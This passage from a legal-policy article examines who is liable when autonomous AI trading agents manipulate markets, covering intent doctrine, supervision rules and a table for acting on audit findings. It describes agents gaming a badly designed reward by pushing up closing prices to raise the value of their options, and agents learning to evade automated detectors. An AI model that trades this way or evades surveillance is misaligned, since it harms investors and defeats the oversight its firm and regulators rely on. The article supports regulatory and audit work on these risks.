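That finding may be the wrong one for a spoofing charge. US law requires that a trader intend to cancel the order when placing it, and an agent that chooses one action at a time may have no such plan. The auditor can still use the frozen copy to estimate how often the agent would leave such an order in place until it filled. If the agent would do so three times in 1,000, it behaves much as Coscia's program did. It is unsettled whether a court would treat that behavior as intent, and prosecutors would still need to identify a person who had that intent.

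The definitions also miss the agent that a firm picked from 20 versions because of a profitable habit. It would buy even if the settlement price were guaranteed, so under these tests it does not intend to influence the price. Any purpose lies in the firm's choice of that version, and the people who chose it may have looked only at its monthly profit.

### The designer

Where a program follows fixed instructions, a court can look at what its author knew. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a program run by B2C2, a market maker, to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine after considering what B2C2's programmer knew and believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The case was a contract dispute about deterministic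 software. Its approach would suit Coscia's cancellation rules better than an agent that found its own strategy, because that agent's author may have known nothing about the strategy.

Jitesh Thakkar's case shows how hard it can be to convict a designer even when the code is simple. Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, built a program for Navinder Sarao. One function made Sarao's order less likely to fill by moving it to the back of the queue whenever another order joined it at the same price. Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing.

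Sarao testified for the government at the 2019 trial in Chicago, but his evidence did not establish that he and Thakkar had agreed to spoof. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors then dropped the case. The CFTC later obtained a civil order against the company.

It is unusual to want an order that always goes to the back of the queue, and the function was useful to a spoofer. But prosecutors had to show that Thakkar knew what Sarao would do with it and meant to help. Jeremiah Park, who wrote Coscia's program, had heard Coscia ask for a decoy, but he appeared as a witness rather than a defendant.

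The developer of a general-purpose language model is even further from the trade than Thakkar was. The developer probably doesn't know that a customer holds options, or which share the agent will buy. An engineer inside a trading firm who rewards an agent for the marked value of the whole account at the close knows much more, but may only have wanted a convenient measure of profit.

The designers of US brokers' trading algorithms can at least be identified, because FINRA requires people at its member firms who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy in shares to register as securities traders. The requirement doesn't cover an outside company that supplies a model.

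### The operator, the broker and the firm

The operator is whoever sets the agent's task and leaves it running. A customer who tells the agent to "get this share above 100 by Friday's close" has used it as a tool, and the instruction is good evidence of intent. The instruction "make as much as you can by Friday" states an aim that every investor shares. If the agent then raises the closing price, the order records may look the same under either instruction.

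The second customer's position changes once somebody points out the pattern, as does that of a firm that receives the auditor's report. Anyone who reads that the agent overpays for shares to raise the value of its options, and then leaves it running with the same options, will find it hard to claim ignorance. An audit finding may therefore be more useful as evidence about trades made after it than about the trades it examined.

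Firms have a reason not to commission audits of their trading agents. US law can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that this applies only if a person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A firm that never thought to test its agent would probably not meet that test.

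Responsibility may also extend to brokers, because the agent's orders go through them. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), on Robinhood's trading agents, notes that questions of responsibility and supervision arise once an assistant starts executing trades. A broker usually has no part in choosing the strategy, so it would be difficult to prove that it intended the manipulation. It is more likely to be liable for weak controls.

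The trading firm is the most obvious defendant, since it profits and can pay. Under Article 12(4) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, when a company manipulates a market, the ban also applies to the individuals who took part in the decision to trade. But with an autonomous agent, perhaps nobody decided to trade on the day, and the relevant decision might be the one to deploy the agent months earlier.

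### Duties that do not depend on intent

In the United States, the market access rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers that have access to an exchange or provide it to customers. They must maintain controls that block orders that appear erroneous or exceed preset credit or capital limits, even if the orders come from customers' agents that the broker says it doesn't control. Their surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of executed trades. The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with few exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

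The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight sent more than four million orders while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. It paid a $12 million penalty in 2013, and the SEC did not need to show that anyone had intended the trades.

Such controls are much better at stopping a runaway program than a small manipulation. The call holder's purchase of 4,000 shares, about $401,000 if the prices are in dollars, could fall within every limit a broker normally sets. Only surveillance that connected the purchase to the options would flag it.

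The rule also doesn't cover futures. The CFTC proposed detailed requirements for automated futures trading in 2015 and withdrew them in 2020. Firms registered with the CFTC generally have to supervise their staff and agents diligently, but many firms that trade only with their own money are not registered.

EU rules are more detailed about testing. Under Article 17 of MiFID II and its technical standards, which the UK inherited, an investment firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, to show that it won't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. A person chosen by senior management must approve its deployment and any substantial update. The firm must monitor the algorithm in real time, be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, and run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation.

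A firm could comply with much of this and never find the problem in the paired runs. An agent that buys shares smoothly in the last ten minutes isn't disorderly, and an engineer who tests it without options in the account won't see that removing them changes its purchases. The phrase "unintended ways" is broad enough to cover manipulation, but firms have more practice at testing for crashes and message overloads.

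Recent guidance has begun to address learning agents. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warned that badly designed reward functions could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets, which describes the marked-value problem fairly well. In 2024 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, stated that a firm's management body remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA was writing about retail investment services, but its reasoning would apply equally to a trading desk.

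In an enforcement case, the FCA's existing regime for individuals may matter more than its recent paper on agentic AI. British firms must certify that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job, and the FCA can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

### Keeping the intent test

Defenders of the intent requirement say, as the Seventh Circuit did in Coscia's appeal, that it protects honest traders. On this view, software changes little, because humans still choose the agent's reward, fund its account and keep its profits. Investigators should ask what those people knew or recklessly ignored.

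Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, wrote in the firm's series of articles *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation doctrine has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". An agent can pursue a goal for long periods without direction at each step, and Davis Polk quotes Hall as calling this "a direct collision" with a system that depends on identifying who decided what, and why. A firm could keep the profits of a scheme that none of its employees had thought of.

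Defenders can answer that ignorance rarely lasts, because alerts arrive, brokers ask questions, and somebody has to explain why the desk makes so much money on expiry days. This answer is good when the conduct continues for months under a rule that accepts recklessness, but weak for a single large episode or for US futures spoofing, where recklessness is not enough. Hall called for prompt action by Congress in place of the "trial-and-error enforcement approach" that, according to Davis Polk, he thinks the United States took with crypto.

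### Judging the effect on prices

The alternative is to ask what the trades did to the market. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, distinguishes cases where the AI is the victim of somebody else's manipulation, causes harm through an ordinary malfunction, serves as a tool for a human manipulator, or manipulates the market itself. Intent is easiest to apply to the human who misuses a tool. For the last case, Azzutti proposes a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation and several layers of criminal and administrative liability.

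Goldstein reaches a similar conclusion from the trading experiments he ran with Dou and Ji. He argues that regulators have looked for communication or intent because people find it hard to sustain a scheme together without them. The algorithms sustained one without either, so he thinks the regulatory approach may have to change. His argument fits collusion better than manipulation by one trader. It also applies more to the United States than to the EU and India, where regulators can often act without proving intent.

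Honest traders can also profit from the market's response to their orders, as the market maker in TradeGauntlet did. A law that punished traders for benefiting from their own price impact would discourage quoting, and firms might stop trading near the close even when their clients needed them to. Regulators would also have to estimate what the price would have been without the suspect's trades.

Azzutti's side could reply by looking for harm that has no other economic explanation. Liability could apply only to trades that profit because they move the price and would otherwise lose money. Of the four strategies compared in the last section, only the audited agent's would meet that test.

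Evidence from the simulator is a sensible basis for deciding which trades to investigate, and perhaps for making a firm give up its profits. It is weaker as the only basis for a heavy penalty, because the firm's expert could dispute the formula the simulator uses for how prices respond to trades.

### Liability for failing to test and supervise

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has emphasised managers' responsibility. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he discussed how trading firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. He stressed rigorous testing and warned that heads of trading will be held responsible if something goes wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In his speech *Principals and Agents* on 11 November 2026, he said that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply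 of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

Under this approach, the regulator asks whether the firm took reasonable care over an agent that might do harm, and doesn't have to decide what the agent intended. The evidence is in the firm's own files, which show, for example, whether it tested the agent with options in the agent's account.

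Someone has to supervise trading agents, however, and people are too slow to check every order. Sarah Breeden told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that relying on a human to oversee every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, proposed automating much of the work. Software beside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds. The firm would combine the results from all its models, regulators would run their own agents on anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors would check the rest. They argue that validating a model once, before deployment, is inadequate for systems that keep changing, which is convincing for an agent that rewrites its own memory. Anonymised data might be a problem for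 cross-product cases, though, unless a customer has the same code at the firm that sold the options and the firm that bought the shares.

A duty to test can easily become mere paperwork. A firm might run the required tests, file the results and be safe from liability while its agent kept pushing up the closing price. Automated controls can also teach an agent to evade the detector while still causing harm, as may have happened with the penalised agent in Byrd's earlier simulation.

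Supporters of a supervision duty can answer that it need not end with testing. A regulator could require the firm either to explain any recurring pattern of losing trades and related gains or to stop the agent. Independent auditors could also test the agent on scenarios its developers hadn't seen. If a firm makes $20 million from an agent's trades and pays a $2 million penalty for poor supervision, it has little reason to improve, so a regulator would have to recover the profit as well.

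Of the three approaches, supervision is the easiest to apply now, because the duties already exist and an auditor can produce the evidence. Someone who told an agent to spoof could still be charged with intentional manipulation. Azzutti also combines approaches, pairing a new definition of manipulation with AI governance requirements that cover an agent from design to retirement.

### Acting on an audit finding

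The auditor can stop or report an agent before deciding purpose or responsibility, because both steps require much less certainty than convicting a trader. The British and EU duty to report reasonable suspicions can cover a firm's own trading. US brokers must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury Department, generally within 30 days, if they have reason to suspect illegal activity involving at least $5,000. In both systems the firm must not warn the person it has reported, so the auditor should go to the compliance department before discussing a report with the trading desk.

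The auditor should keep a frozen copy of the agent before anyone retrains it, because the new version may no longer show the behaviour. The auditor should then test the retrained agent on scenarios that its training did not include. If the agent is suspended, a person should cancel its open orders and take over its holdings, since it may be hedging a real position. Selling everything in the last minutes of the day could move the price at issue.

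The table applies only if the firm has ruled out obvious errors in the simulator. If two rows fit a case, the firm should follow the stricter one.

| Finding | What to do with the agent | Whether to report |
|---|---|---|
| Live alerts, but the trades make money without a price response and don't depend on related positions | Watch more closely and record the innocent explanation | Not on this evidence |
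| Early purchases stop when the options are removed, but continue when the agent can't affect settlement | Watch more closely, since hedging or arbitrage is likely | Not on this evidence |
| The reward pays the agent for raising the marked value of its own holdings, with no sign of this in live trading | Retrain with a different reward before further use | Not yet, but keep the results |
| Early purchases appear only in simulation and stop when the agent can't affect settlement | Retrain or rewrite the instructions, then retest | Not yet, but check past live orders again |
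| Simulated and live behaviour differ widely, or the logs are incomplete | Suspend if the agent can move prices, otherwise reduce its limits and watch | Only if live orders are suspicious, though the gap may breach record-keeping rules |
| Live trades lose money without their price effect, related positions gain, and the purchases stop when the agent can't affect settlement | Suspend | Yes in the UK and EU; in the US, a broker should assess its filing duty at once and other firms should consider reporting voluntarily |
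| Somebody asked for the price effect, or knew of it and left the agent running | Suspend and preserve all messages, instructions and code | As in the row above, with that person kept out of the decision |
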